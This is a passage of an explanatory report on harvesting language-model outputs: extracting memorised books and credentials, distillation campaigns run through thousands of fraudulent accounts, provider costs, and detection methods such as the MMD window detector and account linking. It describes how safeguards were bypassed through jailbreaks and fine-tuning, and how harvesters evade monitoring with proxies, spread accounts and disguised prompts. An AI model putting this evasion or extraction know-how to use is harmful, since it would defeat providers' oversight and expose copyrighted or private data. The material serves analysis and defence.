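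The researchers told the four providers in September 2025, and all except xAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available on Claude's chat site, though Anthropic may simply have been retiring an old model. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December.

Fine-tuning, which some providers offer through their APIs, can sometimes weaken a model's safeguards. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave the models summaries of other books and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages of over 460 words. Before this training, GPT-4o had produced no matching passage longer than 26 words from any of 81 books.

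In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction but rejects the headline percentage. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words, and they generated roughly 100 times as much text as each book contains, so ordinary phrases had many chances to match. The summaries may also have contained some of the original wording. Cooper co-authored both the ChatGPT study and the book study and developed competing measures, but the figures from Liu and colleagues support much of this criticism. When they trained models on one author and tested them on others, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Even so, for one book, *Coraline*, runs of over 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69% of the text.

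Harvesters can also recover short secrets. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports using only the text output of three deployed models to recover memorised credentials, which programs use to log in to online services.

### How often does it happen by accident?

The best evidence on ordinary conversations comes from lawsuits against OpenAI. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles from the news organisations suing the company and found 24 verbatim reproductions, a rate of 0.00012%. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. The news organisations' own experts found similarly low rates. In a separate case brought by authors, OpenAI puts the rate for their books at no more than 0.00007%, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

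The publishers dispute the sample and, in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), ask the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it because the company failed to preserve other logs. A judge has also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected books and news, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs could show whether the filter explains the low rate.

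At the news organisations' rate, the 16 million Claude exchanges in Anthropic's report would contain about 19 such passages. The real number could be very different, because Claude is a different model and the rate covers only those publishers' articles. Even so, someone collecting answers to train a student model will pick up very little of the teacher's training text. Newer models also reproduce little training text when they write at length. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave GPT models the titles and abstracts of published research papers and had the models write the rest. Outside the abstracts, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals.

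Extraction is also a poor way to obtain a book, since a copy of *Harry Potter* costs far less than $120. The people with the most reason to try it are researchers and litigants who want to prove that a model memorised a work, and thieves looking for private information.

### Does a chat page make extraction harder?

Training data can probably be recovered through chat pages, but the main studies used APIs, so they don't show how much. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted settings that chat pages don't offer, such as the maximum length of an answer. A chat page can also give the model hidden instructions not to reproduce long passages. A limit on the number of messages would slow extraction without preventing it. Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude took 738 requests, including the jailbreak attempts, which would take about 15 hours at the pace Wang and colleagues used on chat pages.

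Output filters are a more direct defence because they compare the model's text with known works and block long matches, whatever the prompt was. In early tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini's API sometimes returned an empty answer and a link to an explanation of its copyright safeguards, but the researchers found settings that avoided most of these blocks. Filters also reduced some of Gemini's scores in the fine-tuning experiments. Because chat pages stream their answers, a filter there has to catch a match before the answer is complete.

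A provider could also look for repeated requests for the next part of the same text, or for hundreds of slightly different versions of a request the model has refused. A filter that compares answers with known works would be more effective if it added up the matches across a conversation instead of checking each answer separately, since a book would be extracted in many short pieces. But the filter needs a list of works to compare with, and an exact comparison misses passages with a few changed words. A looser comparison would block more legitimate quotations and standard software licences. Private information is even harder to filter because the provider has no list of it to compare with, although it can search for recognisable formats such as phone numbers.

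OpenAI can evidently search old conversations for particular works, since its expert did so for the court. The publishers allege that OpenAI had the search tools for two years and concealed them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

If a chat product can search the web, an answer that matches a long passage from an article may have been copied from a search result rather than recalled from training data. A harvester who wants to prove memorisation has to rule this out, which is easier through an API without web search.

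### What cannot be recovered

Nobody can reconstruct a model's whole training set from its answers. Nasr and colleagues recovered nearly a gigabyte of text from GPT-Neo 6B, whose training data they put at 400 gigabytes, so more than 99% of it never appeared. They also had a list of passages that the model could complete when given the true beginning, but only about 35% of these appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from other prompts.

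Models memorise some text that is practically impossible to extract. For some books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues could detect memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B even when the probability of generating a passage was as low as 10⁻²⁷. Someone making a billion attempts a second would wait more than 30 billion years on average for a passage with that probability to appear. Detecting such memorisation requires the model's token probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that Anthropic's API and OpenAI's API for GPT-5 do not provide them.

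A model can also retain a story without its wording. Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones* and found no extracted text in its output, only new scenes with the right characters and similar events. A harvester without a copy of the book could easily mistake those scenes for the original. The same problem affects private documents, where the harvester may have nothing to compare the output with.

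Failing to extract a text doesn't show that it was absent from the training data, because the model may not have memorised it or may reproduce it only with a different prompt. An author whose book never appears in a model's answers therefore can't rule out that the provider trained on it.

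## Does the old quarrel over load, revenue and control carry over?

Website operators' complaints about load, revenue and control all apply to language models, but their relative importance differs. Producing an answer costs far more than sending a web page. A competitor trained on the answers could also take more revenue than a scraper takes from a website, and someone collecting answers can benefit without holding a complete copy.

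### What a request costs

Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, can burden even a site built for large crowds. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth Wikipedia and its sister sites used for images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting pictures for AI models. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate. This doubled the normal network traffic, filling some connections for about an hour and slowing page loads for some readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites, can normally absorb such a surge, but crawlers had used up some of the spare capacity.

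Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested articles in data centres near its readers. Most people want the same few articles, which Wikimedia can serve cheaply from these copies. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from a more distant core data centre. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

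Even computationally heavy requests to an ordinary website mostly retrieve something that already exists, whereas a model has to compute each answer. The provider can reuse some computation when many prompts begin with the same text, but the model still has to generate every new token.

At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a 500-token prompt and a 400-token answer cost the customer two cents. *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, assumes a 75% margin on API sales. At that margin, the answer costs Anthropic half a cent to produce. If a website pays five cents to send a gigabyte, sending a 100-kilobyte page costs it a thousandth of that half cent.

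However, harvesters make far fewer requests than web crawlers. Wikimedia has about 25 billion page views a month, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, so bots' 35% share is nearly nine billion. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in total for the three companies it accused in February. Those exchanges might cost $2.3 million at current list prices. TechSpot reports that one company spent $500 million on Claude in a month, largely because it hadn't limited its employees' use. Anthropic would have little reason to complain about the load from 16 million exchanges if the harvesters had paid the normal price.

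### When the fee does not cover the use

A subscriber pays the same fee for ten answers as for ten thousand, up to the plan's limits. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought subscriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI and ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits. It then calculated what the same use would have cost through the API. The table gives its results for the most expensive plans, along with the cost of serving that use at a 75% margin.

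| | Claude Max 20x | ChatGPT Pro 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $200 | $200 |
| Full use at API prices | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Cost to serve full use | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Share of the limit at which the provider breaks even | 10% | 5.7% |

These figures go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis repeated the test in October, and the title of the resulting article, *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), reverses the earlier ranking.

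A harvester can pass the break-even point at a modest pace. At the pace Wang and colleagues used, one chat account yields 36,000 exchanges in 30 days. Suppose each prompt has 500 tokens, the model generates 2,000 tokens including its reasoning, and the prices are those of Fable 5.2:

- input: 18 million tokens × $8 per million = $144
- output: 72 million tokens × $40 per million = $2,880
- total at API prices: $3,024
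- cost to serve at a 75% margin: $756

The provider loses $556 on a $200 subscription. If the model generates only 400 tokens each time, the cost falls to $180 and the provider keeps $20. A harvester who wants long worked solutions therefore costs the provider much more than one who wants short answers.

Ordinary customers can cause the same loss. OpenClaw, a free program, lets people run AI agents that work for hours without supervision. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from running it on their flat-rate plans. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, and says that a single copy could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access in a day. That seems far above typical use. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, a self-described demanding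 user reports metered costs of $25 to $50 a day. Anthropic estimated that developers using Claude Code average $100 to $200 of tokens a month, according to *Anthropic OpenClaw Billing Raises AI Cost Questions*.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had recently joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then shutting it out. But in May, Anthropic let subscribers use such tools again with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). This supports Anthropic's explanation that it needed to control costs, though the separate credit also favors Claude Code, which the ordinary subscription covers.

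Anthropic also said it was managing limited capacity. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that heavy use by agents can make the service less available to everyone else, and Anthropic had already capped use during busy periods. A harvester's automated sessions add to that load, but a browser extension that copies a customer's conversations does not, because the model generates each answer only once, for the customer.

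### Which loss of revenue is largest?

A website loses advertising revenue when people read its copied material elsewhere instead of visiting, not when a crawler merely fetches a page. Wikimedia carries no advertisements but has a similar worry. Search engines that used its articles also sent readers to them, but Mueller and colleagues say AI companies mostly reuse the material without the attribution that attracts new volunteers.

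Chat pages now carry advertisements too. The AI Downside's *‘I Just Feel Ripped Off’* (2026) collected complaints from users who saw them in ChatGPT's paid Go plan. An automated session won't buy anything, but it doesn't replace a human visitor either, so the provider mainly loses the money it spent generating the answer.

Providers can also lose API sales to their own subscriptions. The difference between $8,000 of use and a $200 fee greatly exaggerates this loss, because few subscribers would pay the full price. The Forrester writer, for example, found even $25 a day unacceptable. Providers also offer the discount deliberately. Megalaa and colleagues consider subscriptions a form of marketing and put them at 10% of Anthropic's revenue. Large businesses mostly can't use subscriptions to avoid API prices. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* reports that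 by April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both charging enterprise customers API rates for their coding tools.

A competitor built on the answers could cost a provider much more. TechSpot reports that Lindy, a startup that makes an AI assistant, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and saved "millions of dollars". Anthropic may therefore have lost about as much when Lindy left as it would have earned by selling all 16 million exchanges.

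A cheaper model can compete without being equally good. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers should compare the cost of a completed task, the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. Suppose Claude completes a task at the first attempt for 28 cents, and a rival charges 2.8 cents per attempt but needs three. The rival then costs 8.4 cents per completed task, less than a third as much. But the customer also has to notice the two failures, and doing so may cost more than the tokens, so some customers would still choose Claude.

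Losing customers to a competitor is probably the largest of these losses, but nobody has shown how much of it results from harvesting. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's report, and Lindy might have switched to a cheap model trained without any of those exchanges. There is much better evidence that automated subscribers cost more than they pay, but most of them are not trying to copy the model.

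### Why a model has no last page

A scraper can finish copying a website. If a shop's site has 10,000 pages, 10,000 fetches copy all of it, and another fetch adds nothing until the shop changes a page. The operator knows what it has published and can work out from its logs how much a scraper has taken.

For each prompt, a model has a probability distribution over possible answers, written p(answer | prompt). Each request draws one answer from it, so there is no fixed set of pages to scrape. If an answer has a 1% probability, someone who asks the same question 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens also allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to ask.

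The harvester can only collect a sample, but a student model trained on that sample has its own distribution, q(answer | prompt), which covers prompts that nobody gave the teacher. For example, someone who copies 10,000 solved algebra problems from a website can look up those solutions, while a student model trained on them may also solve a new problem.

The number of exchanges a harvester collects is a poor measure of what the provider has lost, because how closely the student model q matches the provider's model p on a new prompt depends on what those exchanges contain and what the student had already learned. We can say what percentage of a shop's prices someone has copied, but there is no comparable percentage for a model.

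A provider also can't list the answers it wants crawlers to leave alone. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which addresses they may visit. Processor's *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable* calls the file a polite request, which some AI companies have ignored. A chat provider can use it for shared conversations, because each has an address, but an answer has no address before the model generates it. The file is also a poor fit because providers want people to read and use the answers but don't want anyone to train a competitor on them.

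A provider, like a website operator, can't correct a copy held elsewhere. It can fix a fault in its own model, but any student model that has already learned the fault will keep it.

### How banks replaced scraping with APIs

Banks had a similar dispute with data aggregators, which supply budgeting and payment apps with customers' account information. Aggregators used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in as them and copy the information from the screen. American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* reports that banks complained about this and consumers brought class actions.

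In October 2018, JPMorgan Chase (2018) announced that Plaid, a leading aggregator, would get the data through the bank's API instead. Another bank, PNC, sued Plaid in 2020 for allegedly imitating its login page, but the two later reached a data-sharing deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*. Plaid later told American Banker that 80% of its data collection used APIs or was moving to them, and that it scraped only when a bank had no API. Small banks may find an API relatively expensive to run, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, so some scraping is likely to remain.

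The two sides then argued about who should pay. In July 2025, JPMorgan proposed charging aggregators, which it said were selling access to data that it gave them for free. It had received 1.89 billion requests from them in June. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* reports that the bank has since signed contracts covering more than 95% of the requests. It also repeats speculation that Plaid could owe up to $300 million a year. That seems too high, because American Banker's sources put the fee at fractions of a cent per request. At June's volume, even a full cent per request from all aggregators would total about $227 million a year.

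US regulators have not settled the question either. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that generally banned such fees, but a federal court blocked its enforcement a year later (Cooley, *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*). By August 2026, the bureau had sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). The bureau reportedly intended to allow fees after a number of free requests (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Open Banking Regulation in 2026*, 2026). The American Fintech Council argues that the law already prohibits such fees. Experts expected either the banks or the technology firms to sue, depending on the fees the bureau chose (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

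Large banks kept making API deals while the rule was frozen, as American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) describes. They evidently had their own reasons to replace scraping, even without a settled rule on fees.

### Why a paid API does not settle the matter

Model providers sell API access, but companies still harvest answers, partly because the API comes with conditions. With the customer's permission, a bank's API gives an aggregator the data it wants and lets it use that data as it planned. Anthropic's API supplies good training data, but Anthropic forbids customers to use it to copy Claude. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's February complaint that the companies had broken its terms and regional restrictions. They could have done so even while paying for all their access.

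The price is another reason. Jim McCarthy, who helped found the CFPB, told American Banker that banks should charge for "the work, not the bytes". An API price covers the work of generating an answer, but it doesn't compensate the provider for a new competitor. Suppose a rival trained on 16 million exchanges would take $100 million of a provider's sales. To recover that, the provider would have to charge an extra $6.25 per exchange, about 43 times the 14 cents per exchange in the $2.3 million estimate. Ordinary customers wouldn't pay this, so the provider would have to charge it only to customers who are training competing models, and they have good reason to hide what they are doing.

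A provider could still negotiate a training licence with a company that asked openly. JPMorgan reportedly charges different fees for different uses, which sets a precedent for charging more when the data is worth more to the buyer. But a provider might refuse to license a direct competitor at any price, and a licence wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to keep the technology out of China.

The banks' solution would suit brand trackers and auditors better. They scrape chat pages mainly because the API gives different answers, so an API that returned exactly what users see would remove much of their reason to scrape. Some might still scrape, though. Wikimedia offers its text as bulk downloads, but crawlers still fetch it page by page. In a discussion below the article, Mueller suggested that companies prefer tools that work on any website to special arrangements with individual sites.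 However, an editor replying to the article made the fair criticism that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its images for over a decade.

### The charge of double standards

AI companies trained their models on text scraped from the web, so many people had little sympathy when Anthropic complained that others were harvesting its models' answers. Lichtenberg quotes a Reddit user's reaction, "How the turn tables", and notes that Anthropic also faces a case over scraping Reddit. American AI companies defend their data collection as fair use while demanding action against foreign companies that collect answers from American models.

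The criticism is strongest on load. Anthropic restricted OpenClaw because automated programs were using capacity that other customers needed. Wikimedia makes almost the same complaint about crawlers collecting AI training data, although OpenClaw's users were paying for a subscription.

On revenue, a provider can reply that a student model competes directly with its teacher model, whereas a chatbot doesn't replace any particular novel. This distinction is reasonable for novels but much weaker for an encyclopedia or a recipe site, because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may have no reason to visit the site.

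The providers' best defence is that opening thousands of accounts under false names, as the harvesters did, involves deception, while fetching a public web page usually doesn't. But AI companies haven't always respected the limits that others set, as the ignored robots.txt files and Anthropic's settlement over pirated books show.

Anyone who accepts training on public web pages without permission should also accept what Vicuna's developers did, which was to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had published. The same person can consistently object to the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report. It is harder to defend a rule that lets an AI company train on a writer's public work without asking but bars everyone from training on the model's public answers.

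## How well can a provider tell a harvester from an ordinary user?

A provider can usually recognise a harvester that sends large amounts of similar traffic from accounts the provider can link together. It has much more trouble when the harvester spreads natural-looking prompts across thousands of apparently unconnected accounts. Providers don't publish how many campaigns they miss, so outsiders learn about detection from the campaigns that providers caught.

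### The browser and the account

On a chat page, the provider can check whether the client is a real browser with a person at the keyboard. The page runs the provider's code on the visitor's device, and that code can look for signs of automation, such as a setting that browsers switch on when a program controls them. An API has no equivalent check, because every client is a program.

But the check does not show the purpose of the visit. A brand tracker's automated session looks much like a rival lab's, and a browser extension that copies conversations passes easily because the browser and the person are both real. The check can also wrongly flag people who use an AI agent to operate web pages.

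The provider also knows an account's age, payment method and apparent location. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used to reach Claude. They had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections to make it seem to come from ordinary households. Many honest customers use one of these for privacy, so the combination is stronger evidence than any one alone. In another case, Anthropic investigated a new account with a randomly generated email address and found that its operator shared proxies with accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

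An established account doesn't prove that a user is ordinary either. Resellers also use stolen API keys, so their requests can carry a real company's name and payment history. Location is easy to disguise, and most of the accounts in one Moonshot campaign appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Account evidence is weaker on a chat page than on an API. A free chat account has no payment record, and some chat pages don't require visitors to log in.

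### Volume and timing

A simple volume limit catches the least careful harvesters. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than nine times the total it had reported for three other companies in February.

Message volume is better evidence of harvesting on a chat page than on an API. No person would send 860 messages a day on a chat page, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock, but a shop's customer-service chatbot might send far more than that through an API.

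Limiting each account's daily requests is useless against some campaigns, however. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. The requests were spread across 5,380 accounts, so each account averaged fewer than six a day. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop many ordinary customers.

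Timing can connect accounts that look harmless individually. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Ordinary customers' traffic can be synchronised too, since many companies schedule automated jobs for the same hour.

### What the prompts contain

According to Semafor, OpenAI combines machine learning with human review to find users who score its models' answers, try to extract their reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic has classifiers for similar behaviour, and it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a harvesting campaign. Alibaba made itself easier to recognise by adding the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering.

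Legitimate customers do everything on OpenAI's list. A company choosing between two chatbots scores their answers, a mathematics teacher asks for full working, and a software tester generates thousands of invented customer records. A classifier could also easily mistake Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests for harvesting.

Prompts probably reveal less on a chat page than through an API. An API customer can send its own system prompt and tool definitions with every request, so an automated harvesting program may repeat a lot of text that the provider can match across accounts. On a chat page, the provider supplies most of that material itself, so it can compare only what users enter.

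When a company forwards its customers' requests, the prompts are genuine questions from real people. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot both did this. It attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, compared with about 150,000 in the February report.

### Linking accounts to a company

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, because the traffic can move to other accounts. In the Alibaba case, it quickly did so after Anthropic banned one pool. But some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider can therefore trace a shared proxy to a reseller without learning which customer sent a particular request.

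*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether their work moves to other accounts, which can be evidence of harvesting. In simulations, this caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams that had backup accounts. The method is also slow, since a test with twelve weekly periods takes three months.

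Providers can also share information to identify harvesters. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In one case, Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu had another American company's model solve hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The other company would have seen requests for solutions and Anthropic would have seen requests for grades, so they would have had to combine their records to see the whole project. But if one company wrongly flags a customer, sharing that information could lead others to suspect the customer too.

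### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

A provider can also test whether a large batch of prompts, taken as a whole, differs from normal traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) does this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

A small language model first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two questions about diabetes get similar lists, while a question about diabetes and a request for a poem get very different ones. The similarity of two embeddings x and y is

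k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between embeddings x and y, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of σ so the method doesn't depend on a single value.

The detector then compares a window of incoming prompts, X, with an equally large batch of known normal prompts, Y:

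MMD²(X, Y) = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The score is the average similarity between different prompts within the window, plus the same average within the normal batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the window is normal, all three averages are about equal, so the score is near zero. For example, if each is 0.40, the score is 0.40 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.40) = 0. A harvester's prompts might be more similar to each other (0.60) and less similar to the normal batch (0.30), which gives 0.60 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.30) = 0.40.

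Liu and colleagues average this score over 20 normal batches. To set the threshold, they compare 1,000 pairs of normal batches and take the score that 95% of the pairs fall below. The detector flags any window that scores above the threshold. Setup uses only normal batches, so the provider needs no examples of harvesting.

This threshold flagged 0.3% of normal windows, fewer than the 5% that one might expect, apparently because an average over 20 batches fluctuates less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one batch instead of 20, the rate rose to 5.3%.

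### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested windows of 1,500 prompts on fourteen pairings of harvesting prompts with normal ones. One pairing compared medical questions written for harvesting with real medical questions from WildChat. Others compared text derived from Wikipedia with film reviews or news stories. The researchers also mixed the two kinds of prompt, since a window that covers several accounts may contain only a little harvesting.

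For comparison, they adapted two older detectors, PRADA and SEAT, to the same embeddings and windows. The table shows the percentage of windows each method flagged.

| Harvesting prompts in the window | MMD | SEAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 97.9% | 66.3% |
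| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

The PRADA detector dates from a time when harvesters mostly copied image classifiers with artificial pictures. *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that it measures the distance from each new picture to the customer's earlier pictures with the same label. Distances between ordinary pictures roughly follow a bell curve, so PRADA raises an alarm when a customer's distances do not. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) reported that it detected every known attack with no false positives. But *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable for detecting harvesters who send natural pictures, because it relies on oddities that artificial pictures create.

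SEAT trains a model to recognise when two queries are close variations of each other, and flags any account that sends too many such pairs. In its original tests on images, it flagged fewer than 0.05% of normal accounts.

The original versions of PRADA and SEAT do not work on text. Liu and colleagues found that PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of harvesters, so an alarm was almost no help in telling them apart. SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of harvesters. The adapted versions in the table did better partly because they flag unusually regular traffic as well as unusually irregular traffic.

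MMD needs a lot of prompts. In a test on five of the pairs, it caught 74.4% of windows with 5% harvesting when each window had 1,500 prompts, but only 1.2% when each had 100. With batches of just 50, it missed all the natural-looking prompts in a later benchmark, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*

A harvester who knows about the detector can choose prompts that resemble normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this disguise on a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When harvesting made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one version and 78% with the other. At 10% and above, the detector still caught every window. The disguise also made the copied data less useful. The student model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 67%, and since random guessing would score about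 50%, it lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. This was one simple task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined harvester might do better.

### Is normal traffic normal enough?

The detector depends on a clean sample of normal traffic, which a provider may not have. Liu and colleagues added harvesting prompts to their reference sample. When these made up 1% of the sample, the detector caught 31.0% of windows with 5% harvesting, down from 59.7%. When they made up 5%, it wrongly flagged 62.7% of normal windows, because clean traffic now looked unusual. A provider that discovers a campaign months after it began may have to rebuild its reference sample as well as ban the accounts.

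Only one of the fourteen pairs used real chats as its normal traffic. The others used collections such as film reviews, which are far more uniform than what people ask a chatbot. Khilar used a million messages from WildChat, which makes the results more relevant to chat pages. In that test, MMD had a false alarm rate of 11.6%, although Khilar had set it to 1%.

Khilar explains that such monitoring is difficult because ordinary users also act in concert. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's employees may all paste the same template. A campaign is noticed only if it looks more unusual than any of these innocent groups in the same week. Because the size of those groups changes over time, Khilar advises providers to set thresholds using whole past weeks of real traffic and to expect about twice the planned number of false alarms.

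### What a flag is worth

Even a false positive rate of 0.3% can produce mostly false alarms if harvesting is rare. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 windows, and one in 1,000 consists entirely of harvesting. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured:

- harvesting windows flagged: 100 × 100% = 100
- normal windows flagged: 99,900 × 0.3% = about 300
- share of flags that are right: 100 ÷ 400 = 25%

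That would be quite useful for choosing cases for a person to review, but normal windows would trigger three out of four automatic bans. At the 11.6% false-positive rate in Khilar's test, the provider would flag nearly 11,600 normal windows, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be right even if it caught every harvester.

Waiting for a second flag helps less than it might seem, because false alarms on the same account aren't independent. A customer whose work is unusual this week will probably have unusual work next week too, and may be flagged again.

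The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, because nobody outside the providers knows how common harvesting is. A provider can raise the share of correct flags by checking only accounts that already look suspicious. If one in 20 windows from those accounts contains harvesting, about 95% of the flags will be correct.

### Too few prompts per account

Many harvesting accounts send fewer than the 1,500 prompts needed to fill a window. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 each. The provider therefore has to link accounts to fill a window, and some campaigns require linking many more accounts than others.

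| Campaign | Average exchanges per account | Accounts needed to fill one window |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | 667 | 3 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | About 860 | 2 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 56 | 27 |
| July campaign against OpenAI, two days | 4 | 375 |

These are averages, and some accounts send far more. Anthropic said in February that Moonshot had made its 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. That is an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account, which is enough for a provider to test an account of that size separately.

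The provider could avoid linking accounts by putting everyone's prompts into the same windows, but this would heavily dilute the harvesting prompts. If they made up 1% of all traffic, a typical window would contain about 15 of them, a fifth of the lowest level that Liu and colleagues tested.

Khilar tried to find linked accounts from their prompts alone, by looking for accounts whose topics moved away from normal traffic in the same direction. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that were no busier than ordinary ones, so checks on individual accounts caught almost nothing. The best group method caught campaigns of mathematics questions in all 17 test weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

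However, those 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms under control.

The method also can't distinguish harvesting from testing. Khilar simulated customers who used three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems. An earlier version of the detector flagged these customers in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged harvesters.

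Prompt analysis is more promising once other evidence has exposed part of a campaign. Given 30% of the harvester's accounts, Khilar's method brought the total identified to 96–100%, though this test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size. A provider could, for example, start with accounts that share a payment card or proxy and use their prompts to find the rest.

Forwarded requests may evade any detection method based on prompts. If an account's traffic is statistically identical to that of real users, a test can't flag the account more often than it flags real users. Khilar did not simulate this case. Forwarding might still leave traces, such as several people's unrelated conversations in one account. Anthropic identified the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded, so a provider evidently has other ways to detect them.

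### Privacy and the cost of false alarms

To learn what normal traffic looks like, a provider has to store and analyse the prompts of people it has no reason to suspect. Converting the prompts into embeddings does not make them anonymous, because embeddings are useful only if they preserve meaning. The embedding of a question about a rare illness still contains information about that illness, and a provider that wants to link accounts must also record who asked the question.

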